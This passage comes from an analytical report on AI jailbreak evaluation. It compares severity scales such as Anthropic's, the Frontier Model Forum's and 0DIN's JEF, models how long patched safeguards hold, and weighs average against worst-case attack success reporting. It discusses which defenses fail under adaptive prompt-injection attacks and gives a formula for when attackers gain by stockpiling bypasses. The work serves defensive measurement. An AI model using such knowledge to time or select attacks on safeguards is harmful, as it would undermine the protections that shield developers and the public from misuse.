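and two bypasses with the same total carry the same risk. This fits Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". The difficulty is that the factor has to be the same on all four axes.

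A bypass that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, so both land in the same band wherever Anthropic draws the boundaries. The first gives experts a powerful new tool, but it works on one target, takes great skill to use and is known only to the person who reported it. The second gives novices mild help and is moderately easy to find and use. If each point of capability gain multiplies the risk by five and each point on any other axis doubles it, the first bypass has a relative risk of $5^4 = 625$ and the second $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which makes the first almost 16 times as dangerous despite the same calculated rating.

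The axes also overlap. A simple prompt that works on the first try is easy to use and easy to find by accident, so it scores highly for both ease of weaponization and discoverability, and the sum partly counts its simplicity twice.

Anthropic's rule for raising ratings helps in some of these cases, because graders can raise the first bypass's rating if they think the total understates its danger. The rule can't correct a rating that is too high. If developers have to treat overrated bypasses as urgent, they have less time for the others. That may be acceptable if underrating a dangerous bypass is much worse than overrating a minor one.

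*CyberDualEval* (2026) describes a four-level rubric that rates a model's output by how much work remains before someone could cause unauthorized damage, which avoids adding up separate scores. At the lowest level, the output proves that a flaw exists, for instance by crashing a program, but only an expert could turn it into an attack. Output that gives an attacker a clearly dangerous foothold, such as access to an organisation's internal network, rates higher because less work remains. When the remaining work is hard to judge, graders consider how much skill someone would need to finish it.

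Rating bypasses only by how much work remains gives a natural order without weights, but leaves out part of what Anthropic's scale covers. Under this method, two identical outputs get the same level even if one came from a secret technique that works once and the other from a public prompt that works on everything.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists three factors: capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. Ferreira does not list discoverability.

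Leaving discoverability out of a severity rating would make the rating more stable. On Anthropic's scale, a secret bypass gets a higher rating when someone posts it online, even though the technique hasn't changed. Graders also have to guess whether attackers already know about it, which is hard to check. A rating based on the other three factors would stay the same after a leak, and the developer could decide separately how fast to respond.

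The disadvantage is that people tend to use severity ratings to decide which bypasses to fix first. A bypass circulating on public forums and one known only to a trusted researcher could get the same rating, although the developer needs to fix the public one much sooner.

The Forum can get more developers to agree than a single company can. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), names six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include the developer of Grok, the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests.

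### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, which pays researchers for working bypasses, already uses a scale of its own. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

$$\mathrm{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.30\,RT + 0.30\,FD)$$

Here $BV$ is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique works on, and $BM$ is the share of tested models it works on. Retargetability, $RT$, is the share of tested subjects an attacker can adapt the technique to, or 0 if it can't be adapted. Fidelity, $FD$, is the average quality of the output.

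0DIN measures fidelity with standard tests on subjects such as illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Most of the tests look for specific content that a useful answer would contain, and the Harry Potter test measures how much text the response shares with the original chapter. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, March 2026) announced that 0DIN had seven active tests and used the framework to sort hundreds of submissions a month.

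0DIN's inputs are shares, so adding them raises fewer problems than adding Anthropic's ordinal scores, but the result depends heavily on the weights. The table shows 0DIN's worked example followed by two hypothetical bypasses that an attacker cannot adapt to other subjects.

| Bypass | Vendors | Models | Retargetability | Fidelity | JEF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN's example | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 3 subjects | 80% | 6.95 |
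| Copies a Harry Potter passage from every model | 5 of 5 | 31 of 31 | 0 | 100% | 7.0 |
| Gets full nerve agent instructions from one model | 1 of 5 | 1 of 31 | 0 | 100% | 3.5 |

The bypass for copying a novel scores twice as high as the one for getting nerve agent instructions. The formula gives 40% of the weight to the number of vendors and models affected and has no term for how much harm the output could do or whether the attacker could have found it elsewhere. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that only retrieved freely available text would provide no capability gain and would score nothing.

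The weights make more sense for 0DIN, which collects bypasses across the whole industry. A technique that works against five companies affects more users and needs five fixes. A developer with one model to protect has little use for knowing how many other companies' models a technique works on. To screen out easy bypasses, 0DIN also requires a technique to work on at least one model from a company other than xAI, Mistral and Cohere, whose models it considers too willing to break their own content policies.

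JEF's formula would also give a fairly high score to a technique that works everywhere but produces useless output, since fidelity accounts for only 30% of the total. In practice, 0DIN accepts a submission only if the output scores at least 70% on the relevant test, or 80% for copyrighted text. This minimum serves a similar purpose to Anthropic's rule that scoring stops when capability gain is zero.

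### Who assigns the score

Developers have an interest in low ratings for bypasses of their own models, because a high rating can bring bad publicity, expensive fixes and, as Anthropic found in June, government action. Gleave describes the effect in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Even when reports come from FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers, the companies listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

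Anthropic's floor only partly limits this problem. A developer can't override the calculated rating with a lower one, but it can reach a low rating by scoring the axes strictly, and the capability gain axis leaves the most room for judgement. Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft from governments, academics and other companies. Resilient Cyber would go further and move such a scale to an independent body, because a scale owned by the companies it rates has the same credibility problem as software vendors scoring their own flaws. It favours OWASP, a non-profit that develops security standards and has its own draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's writer is a founding member of that project.

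People who report bypasses can have an incentive to rate them as more severe, since a more severe finding may earn more money or attention. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), which examines CVSS ratings of bug bounty reports, notes that an agreed rating can reflect the reporter's account of the flaw. In one case, the bug bounty platform Huntr rated a flaw 8.1 ("high" by the usual CVSS labels), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 3.5 ("low").

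Graders of AI bypasses may well disagree at least as much as CVSS graders do, since CVSS has had many years of use and detailed guidance. *Narratives Mislead* points out that no benchmark records how far independent assessors differ on the same report, and recommends collecting several ratings of each report, with reasons. Developers could try this with the new scales by giving the same ten bypasses to graders from a company, a government and a university. Publishing the score on every axis next to the overall band would show where the graders disagree. Nguyen and colleagues object to merging different measures into one number, and their objection applies here because a band alone hides the reason for a disagreement.

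### Lessons from CVSS

Critics of CVSS mostly object to how people use it. Resilient Cyber argues that the base score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The article cites research that found that fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity was no better than choosing them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

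Security teams also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It draws on more than 1,400 features, including data on real attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, one version let organisations cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the work that ranking by CVSS required.

Anthropic's scale partly addresses this criticism, because ease of weaponization and discoverability both concern the likelihood of an attack. But graders estimate them when a report comes in, whereas EPSS uses evidence of what attackers are doing. Developers of hosted models could collect such evidence by searching their records for accounts that used a known technique, and raise the rating if they find any.

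Severity also depends on where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that bypassing a customer service chatbot is very different from using the same bypass on an agent with access to a company's production systems. A rating of the technique alone would be the same in both cases, so the companies that deploy the models would have to adjust it for their own systems. The newsletter's writer expects that most won't, because most never did so with CVSS.

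Scales also give wrong ratings when applied to harms their designers didn't have in mind. *CRESS* (2026) tested CVSS on attacks against computer hardware. CVSS has no category for stolen designs, so graders had to represent the theft indirectly, and the theft of a design was rated more dangerous than the same theft followed by an attack on the hardware. Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, argues in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* that CVSS still suits many security flaws in AI systems but that safety problems need ratings specific to each customer.

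Anthropic's scale could have the same problem outside cyberattacks. Its breadth axis counts the vulnerabilities and types of attack that a technique works on, because a hacker with more targets can do more damage. A bypass that revealed only the key step in making a biological weapon could score 0 for breadth.

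## How long does a patched safeguard hold?

Severity ratings help a developer decide which bypass to fix first. The danger also depends on how long the fix takes and how long it lasts, because attackers can use a bypass only until the developer closes it. Three clocks measure this:

- Time to first bypass runs from the release of a safeguard to the discovery of the first working bypass.
- Time to fix runs from the discovery of a bypass to the patch that closes it.
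- Time to re-break runs from that patch to the discovery of the next working bypass.

Time to first bypass can be very short. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) mentions a leading defense that people publicly broke within hours of its release. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a classifier system to public attack for a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part, and one team won a reward for a universal bypass. With fewer participants, the same system might have lasted much longer.

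People can also disagree about whether a bypass has happened. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the demonstration only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, and did not defeat the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. The demonstration therefore ends the measured time to bypass under the researcher's definition but not under Anthropic's.

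### The share of time exposed

Suppose a developer takes $F$ days on average to fix a bypass, and each patch holds for $R$ days on average before someone finds the next one. The system then alternates between $F$ days with a working bypass and $R$ days without one, so over a long period the share of time exposed is

$$E = \frac{F}{F+R}$$

If fixes take 2 days and patches hold for 10, the system is exposed for 2 days in every 12, or 17% of the time. Either halving the time to fix or doubling the time patches hold would cut this to 9%.

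Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) forecasts that, for misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, highly effective, publicly known universal bypasses will be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 10% to 20% of the time. The company also said that it could often fix a bypass by adjusting its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, while a new kind of defense would take weeks to months. To meet this forecast, a patch that took one day to make would have to hold for 4 to 9 days, and one that took ten days would have to hold for 40 to 90. A redesign that took 60 days would have to hold for 240 to 540.

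The forecast covers only bypasses that anyone could find with an internet search. An attacker may find one privately and use it for weeks before the developer learns of it. If the developer takes 20 days to learn of the bypass and 2 days to fix it, the system is exposed for 22 days. With a 10-day time to re-break, the share of time the system is exposed rises from 17% to 69%. Developers usually know when they received a report but not when the first attacker found the bypass, so fix times measured from the report understate the exposure.

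The formula also assumes that bypasses come one at a time. If a second bypass is already circulating when the developer patches the first, the time to re-break is zero.

Two systems that are exposed for the same share of the time can differ in how much they help an attacker. One may be exposed for 2 days in every 12 and another for 20 days in every 120, which is about 17% of the time for both. Anthropic assumes that a weapon-builder without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person could get much more done in 20 uninterrupted days than in 2.

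### Patches that still hold

Time to re-break is harder to measure than time to fix, because some patches will still be holding when the developer calculates it. These results are right-censored, like those of tests that end before anyone finds a bypass.

Suppose a developer has released eight patches. Attackers broke four of them, after 3, 6, 10 and 20 days. The other four have held so far, for 8, 15, 25 and 30 days. A standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates the share of patches that last beyond day $t$ as

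$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $t_i$ are the days on which patches broke, $d_i$ is the number that broke on that day, and $n_i$ is the number that had lasted until then and were still under observation.

| Day | Patches under observation | Broken that day | Estimated share still holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 60% |
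| 20 | 3 | 1 | 40% |

The patch that has held for 8 days counts toward the estimate on days 3 and 6 but not from day 10 onward, because nobody knows yet whether it will last that long. The estimated share of patches still holding falls below half on day 20, so the median time to re-break is 20 days.

The eight patches have held for 117 days in total and broken four times. If the risk of a break is the same every day, that is about one break every 29 days, and with a two-day fix the exposure is about 6%. Averaging only the four broken patches gives 9.75 days and an exposure of 17%, almost three times as high, because it leaves out the time the other four have held.

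With only four breaks, the 95% confidence interval for the average time to re-break runs from about 11 to 107 days, so the exposure could be anywhere from 2% to 15%. The method also assumes that attackers try equally hard throughout. A patch may last longer only because fewer people attacked it, so developers should record the expert hours spent attacking each patch as well as the days it has lasted.

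### Measured times to fix

Published times to fix range from a day to more than a month, and several are for ordinary security flaws in AI products. In July 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The security company Aurascape reported another flaw in the same product on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI patched it within two weeks. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers steal data from Grok users. Researchers reported it in June 2026, and Grok was still leaking data in August. The time to fix was at least about seven weeks, so this result is also right-censored.

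The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 shows how long it took to repair one misuse safeguard. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, suspended it on 12 June and, on 30 June, announced a classifier that blocked the reported technique. The fix took up to 18 days from the suspension, but the public could use the vulnerable model for only about three. Withdrawing a model can keep the exposure short even when the repair is slow, though every legitimate user loses access too. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

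Building a patch may take up little of the time between a bypass and its fix. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, while deployment could add days. Developers may therefore gain more by noticing bypasses and deploying fixes sooner than by speeding up training.

### Measured times to re-break

Repeated testing by the AI Security Institute is the closest thing to a published measure of how long it takes to break a patched safeguard again. Between May and August 2025, its testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. They filed more than a dozen detailed reports in roughly three months, or about one a week. VentureBeat reports that testers found seven universal bypasses of ChatGPT Agent before its launch. A year later, the institute found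 universal bypasses of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours.

In 2025, as with GPT-5.6, the testers had inside information that real attackers lack, and OpenAI had turned off account bans for them. Some of the 2025 reports also described faults in how the product was set up, so weekly reports did not quite mean a new bypass every week. By the end of that period, finding a universal bypass took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings in OpenAI's monitoring, which would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned. The number of days between bypasses might not reflect this improvement in the safeguards.

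### How long old bypasses keep working

Sometimes a developer leaves a known bypass open from one model to the next. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every harmful request made without an attack. The FAR.AI team then tried a bypass that someone had shared on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded on 99.6%.

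DeepSeek could still add classifiers to its own hosted service, where the team ran the tests, but it can't patch copies of the model that people have already downloaded. For those copies, the time to fix is infinite, and the share of time exposed is 100% from the first bypass onward.

Older evidence on hosted models shows that a single update can weaken many attacks at once. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reran 12 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. Every attack except PAIR became less effective against GPT-3.5 on 16 February, the first test after OpenAI moved it to a new version. Prompts that people shared online lost most of their effect, while three automated attacks stayed fairly stable. GPT-4 stayed on the same version throughout, and only two attacks on it weakened, both slightly.

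The timing suggests that new versions close more bypasses than the small changes between them do. However, the study covers one version change at one company, and we can't tell from it whether OpenAI was targeting these attacks. Because the tests were two weeks apart, we also can't date a failure to within less than two weeks.

Earlier bypasses may have lasted for months. A figure of 240 days is usually attributed to a study of 15,140 bypass prompts collected from 131 online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. Failure First, a history of the subject, says that the earliest effective prompts lasted more than 240 days before developers patched them, whereas PhyseaWiki says that one persisted online for that long. Persistence online is weaker evidence that a bypass kept working, since people can go on sharing a prompt after it stops working.

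Published attacks tend to become less effective as models improve. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that, across 11 attacks and 12 models, success rates were generally lower on newer models in the same family. However, larger models could be more vulnerable to complicated attacks because they were better at following them.

Safeguards also become less effective as attackers adopt new techniques. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a detector that missed 0.2% of attacks when new and 5.5% nine months later, because the attacks had changed. The researchers simulated this change by sampling prompts from a public website in proportion to users' votes during 2023, so the 5.5% reflects which attacks were popular there and may not match the miss rate on real traffic.

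### Blocking one prompt or a whole class

A patch can reduce the reported prompt's success rate to zero and still fail as soon as someone rewords the prompt. Testers therefore need to retest with variants to find out whether the patch blocks the whole class of similar attacks and so forces attackers to find a new technique.

In a test of this kind, Peng and colleagues gave each defense one successful example from each of six types of attack, and a language model wrote many similar prompts for the defense to learn from. They then attacked with new examples of the same types and with unseen variants. The best method, which retrained the classifier that screens prompts, cut the average ASR more than 240-fold on the same types and more than 15-fold on the variants. Another method, which used a language model to write text-matching rules, did almost as well on the same types but lost much more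 of its effect on the variants.

After a 15-fold reduction in success rate, a variant that worked on 45% of attempts before the patch would still work on 3%. Someone who made 50 independent attempts at that rate would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

A retest should therefore check the patch separately against the reported prompt, new prompts that use the same technique, and unseen variants of the technique. It should also measure refusals of ordinary requests, because a classifier that blocks everything would pass the other tests. The table shows how two hypothetical patches might perform.

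| Test | Before the patch | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported prompt | 90% succeed | 0% | 0% |
| Same technique, new prompts | 90% succeed | 70% | 2% |
| Unseen variants | 80% succeed | 75% | 8% |
| Ordinary requests | 1.0% refused | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Patch A blocks little more than one prompt, while Patch B blocks most of the class but makes things slightly worse for ordinary users. If a developer reported only the first row, the patches would look identical.

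The variants have to stay out of the patch's training data, or the retest will measure only what the classifier has memorised. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its first paid testing programme by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The ASR fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

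People wrote those later prompts, so the test is more realistic than one that uses program-generated variants. But they wrote them against the unpatched classifier. A stricter test would let people attack the patched system and measure the time to re-break, which is how long they take to find a way around it.

Some classes of attack are much easier to block than others. When Chu and colleagues added a small classifier, Prompt-Guard, the average ASR of the strongest attack in their study fell from 87% to 0%. That attack starts from a fixed template, so its prompts resemble one another. The ASR of TAP, which writes a new prompt for each request, fell only from 65% to 59%. A patch may also make an attack harder without blocking it. PhyseaWiki describes a case in which Anthropic retrained models against a known bypass, but attackers could still succeed with a longer prompt.

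### Are attackers saving their best bypasses?

All these measurements depend on people revealing the bypasses they find. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that some attackers have a reason to hold theirs back. Using a bypass makes it easier for the developer to discover and patch, and attackers may gain more by waiting for a more capable model. If they are holding back, the attacks seen today are weaker than those they could use, and safeguards look stronger than they are.

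The essay makes the trade-off precise with a simple model. Let $h$ be the half-life of a bypass, the time after which it has an even chance of still working, and $\tau$ the time in which AI capabilities double. The value of using the bypass now is 1, and each doubling adds another 1. The expected value of waiting $\Delta$ months is then

$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

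The first factor is the chance that the bypass still works, and the second is what it would be worth. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

$$\Delta^* = \max\left(0,\; \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right)$$

The essay uses 4.3 months for $\tau$, based on METR's measurements of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing. The table shows the results for four half-lives.

| Half-life of the bypass | Best time to wait | Expected value, compared with using it now |
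|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 3.4 times |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about three months. METR's November 2026 estimate is that capabilities double every 3.6 months, which lowers the threshold to about two and a half months.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how long an unused bypass lasts. The essay compares bypasses to secret software flaws, which survive a median of about five years before someone discovers and discloses them. But a software flaw can stay in the same code for years, while AI companies replace their models every few months, though the DeepSeek bypass survived such a replacement. Most of the 28 bypasses that Zhu and colleagues tested do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers, but developers could learn from those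 bypasses, which they couldn't do with a secret one.

A saved prompt can also stop working without any patch. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on twelve models, and 151 of them (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model. A prompt that was reliable on one model was more likely to be reliable on another if both were built from the same base model. Saved prompts are therefore less likely to work for an attacker who waits for a much stronger model, since that model may well have a new base. An attacker who has saved a general technique and can use it to write new prompts has a better chance.

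The assumption that a task's value to a criminal grows in proportion to its length is also uncertain. The essay acknowledges that the value could level off or grow faster. The smaller jailbreak tax on more capable models supports the argument.

Impatience, which the model omits, shortens the wait. Suppose an attacker values a gain 5% less for each month of delay, because of the risk of arrest or a need for money. The best wait is then $1/(\ln 2/h + 0.05) - \tau$ months. For a bypass with a 12-month half-life, this cuts the wait from 13 months to 5. An attacker who can use a bypass without exposing it can use it both now and later.

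Rewards give people who find bypasses another reason to report them promptly. Anthropic's programme paid up to $26,000 for a universal bypass in 2025, which the company calculated as $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. The company argues that anyone who keeps a bypass secret risks others finding and exposing it, including paid testers and people who post their finds online. It also watches black markets, since a higher price there would weaken the incentive to report. A reward of $26,000 would probably not tempt a state-backed group, and the essay describes it as reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling bypasses. It offers no direct evidence of this, though successful stockpiling would leave little evidence to find.

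If attackers do hold back, this distorts some measurements much more than others. The AI Security Institute pays its testers to use their best techniques, so their results should be largely unaffected, although more skilled attackers may appear once models are worth attacking. Counts of bypasses found in real use and the measured time to re-break are more affected. If someone breaks a patch on day 5 and keeps the bypass secret, the developer records the patch as still holding on day 30, and the survival curve is too high.

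If attackers save bypasses for stronger models, polished techniques should appear in unusual numbers soon after a major release, and some should also work on the older models it replaced. To check, developers could run every bypass found in the weeks after a launch against their previous models. If a technique works on those too, someone may have had it for months, though it could also be a new discovery that happens to work on both.

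## Should results report the average case or the worst case?

A safeguard test can produce hundreds of thousands of results, which testers have to combine into a few figures. They combine results across repeated attempts, different attacks, harmful requests and domains. For each of these, they can take the average, which describes a typical result, or the attacker's best result, which is the worst case for the developer.

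Suppose testers try two attacks on ten requests, making five attempts per attack on each request, or 100 attempts in all. Attack A succeeds once on each of requests 1 to 4, and Attack B succeeds once on each of requests 4 to 9. Requests 1 to 5 belong to one domain and the rest to another.

| How the testers combine the results | ASR |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 10% |
| Best attempt on each request, averaged over requests and attacks | 50% |
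| The same, for the better attack only | 60% |
| Best attempt with either attack, averaged over requests | 90% |
| Best attempt with either attack, in the weaker domain only | 100% |

The gap between 60% and 90% comes from the order of the steps. An attacker who has to choose one attack for every request gets 60%, while one who can switch attacks gets 90%, which is the union of the two. For any set of attacks $A$ and $n$ requests,

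$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\mathrm{ASR}_a \;\le\; \max_a \mathrm{ASR}_a \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a S_{i,a}$$

where $S_{i,a}$ is 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 if not. The average attack is never better than the best one, which is never better than the union.

### How CASCADE combines its results

Published figures often take the best result over some of these things and the average over others. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 defenses in a study from September. Their ASR for one attack is

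$$\mathrm{ASR}_{@max\_q} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d}\max_{n,v} S_{d,n,v}$$

where $D$ is a set of 100 harmful requests and $S_{d,n,v}$ is 1 if attempt $n$ with version $v$ of the attack succeeds on request $d$. This takes the best attempt and version within a fixed budget, then averages over requests. To score a defense, Luo and Han calculate the percentage by which it cuts this ASR for each of five representative attacks, and average the five percentages.

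Luo and Han allow between 5 and 80 attempts per request, depending on the type of attack. When they sent unmodified requests to Vicuna, 58% succeeded within 5 attempts and 98% within 80. On Claude Sonnet 4, the success rates were 5% and 9%. The five attacks have four different limits on attempts, so their average success rate doesn't represent any single attacker.

The average can also be far below the success rate of the strongest attack. On Claude Sonnet 4 without added defenses, the five attacks succeeded on 44%, 2%, 8%, 60% and 12% of requests. The average is about 25%, but an attacker who picked the best one would succeed on 60%. Trying all five would succeed on at least 60%, and possibly on every request if the attacks worked on different ones.

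Averaging over models hides even larger differences. Two of the five attacks had similar average success rates across six models, 59% and 55%, but on Llama 2 the first succeeded on 2% of requests and the second on 97%.

The same problem affects the scores for defenses. The combination that Luo and Han recommend when memory is limited cut the ASR by 86.7% on average. That could mean that every attack kept about 13% of its original success, or that the defense stopped four attacks completely and the fifth kept about two thirds of its success. In the second case, an attacker would use the fifth.

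Percentage reductions also give weak attacks as much influence as strong ones, since falls from 2% to 0% and from 100% to 0% both count as 100% reductions. Luo and Han largely avoid this by testing defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where all five attacks originally succeeded on more than 90% of requests. They left out the most advanced models partly because attacks almost never succeeded in pilot runs, leaving little to reduce.

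### Grok 4.5's five prices

The choice between average and worst case also applies across misuse domains. FAR.AI's estimated costs for finding a universal bypass of Grok 4.5 ranged from $102 for chemical weapons to more than $14,200 for biological weapons. The table summarises the costs across the five domains for Grok, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a hypothetical model that costs $50 to break in one domain and more than $14,200 in each of the others.

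| Model | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | at least $2,962 | $164 | $102 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | at least $3,159 | $393 | $307 |
| Hypothetical model | at least $11,370 | over $14,200 | $50 |

Grok's mean is 18 times its median because biology accounts for 96% of the total. Under the labels that Timm and colleagues use, Grok's safeguards would be "moderate" by the mean but "weak" by the median or the minimum. Grok and Gemini also look almost equally strong by the mean, although Gemini costs about two to three times as much to break in every domain where the team found a bypass.

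The median works better for Grok because it doesn't depend on the exact cost in biology, which nobody knows. But it would rate the hypothetical model equal to Claude Fable 5, even though anyone with $50 could break the hypothetical model's safeguards in one domain. Only the minimum shows that weakness, but it gives no credit for the four strong domains.

### The case for the worst case

An attacker with five techniques will use the one that works, so the average success rate over all five doesn't show what that attacker can achieve. The average also depends on how many weak attacks the testers include. Maple and colleagues tested 36 configurations, which had an average ASR of 16% on Mistral-7B. Six configurations that shared one setting averaged 66% and included the best one, so leaving out the other 30 would have roughly quadrupled the average without changing the maximum.

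The strongest evidence comes from the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran on 12 published defenses. Two of these, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against misuse by the user. RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, let through 98% of attempts under one adaptive attack and 96% under another. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist attacks, let through 100%.

The others address prompt injection. For seven of them, the team compared a fixed attack with an automated search of up to 800 queries per case. The table gives the share of cases in which each method succeeded on two models.

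| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

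On Gemini, the static test made PIGuard and MELON look perfect. On GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate was 0% even without a defense, so the static test couldn't show whether any defense helped. The adaptive search found differences between the defenses, but with about 80 cases, a ten-point gap could be chance. The team also excluded some cases for Protect AI.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. For 23 of the 30 pairings of a model and a defense in their results, fewer than 10% of submissions succeeded. But in all 29 scenarios that overlapped with the automated search, at least one person succeeded. An average over submissions would make these systems look fairly safe, mostly because many of the people submitting were inexperienced. (A few pairings show a rate of 0.0%, possibly because the competition's own scoring also required the model to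 finish the user's task.)

An attacker can also choose which model to attack. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so the safety of the whole field depends on its weakest capable models. Of the four models tested, Grok was the cheapest to break in every domain except biology. Stronger safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would therefore not have raised the lowest price of breaking a model in those four domains.

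### The case for averages

Testers may find a worse case if they search longer, so the worst case has no fixed value. Across the 29 scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, the best individual who attempted them all in 75%, and the participants together in 100%. Each figure is a worst case for a different amount of effort. The search ran once per scenario, while up to several hundred people tried each one. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would also succeed much more often against GPT-5 Mini with a larger budget.

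A developer can get a better worst-case result by testing less. Suppose each tester independently has a 10% chance of breaking a system. A developer that hires five testers has a 41% chance of finding at least one break, and one that hires 50 has a 99.5% chance. The expected average success rate per tester is 10% in both cases, though the estimate from five testers is less precise.

The worst case also stops distinguishing systems once testers have broken all of them. The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so reporting only whether anyone succeeded would give a system broken in ten minutes the same mark as one that took seven hours. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the deterministic defenses it tested had almost no robustness against adaptive attackers with full access to the model, though it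 cautions that such defenses may still have practical value. It also proves lower bounds on robustness for some randomised defenses. Successful attacks give upper bounds, so a system's true worst case lies between the two.

A worst-case score can depend on a single test example. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that removing the worst example from a test set would probably change a classifier's worst-case score. The average also depends on how testers choose examples, but one example among hundreds has little effect on it.

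The judge may also have scored that single item wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 responses to one attack on Vicuna, each of which a scoring program had picked as the best of several. In 31 of them, the model had only restated the request in English. The judge, a classifier, still counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those successes contained no answer. Picking the best response had favoured the kind that fools the judge. They recommend checking the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best response, instead of testing the judge on individual responses.

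The Risk Coverage Rate used in *JailBound* (2026) is especially exposed to this problem. It is the share of risk categories in which at least one attack succeeded. Suppose a test has ten categories with 100 attacks each. A system that fails once in every category has an ASR of 1% and a Risk Coverage Rate of 100%, while one that fails 30 times in each of three categories has an ASR of 9% and a Risk Coverage Rate of 30%. If the judge wrongly counts 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, as FAR.AI's graders did, a category with no real successes has about a 90% chance of counting as broken.

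Averages can also predict where a stronger attacker will succeed. Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of their random attacks with those of attacks that an experienced tester had chosen. The ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini ranked in almost the same order under both sets of attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the tester built attacks from the same collection of techniques, so the averages might not predict the success of someone who invents a new one.

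### What the attacker can choose

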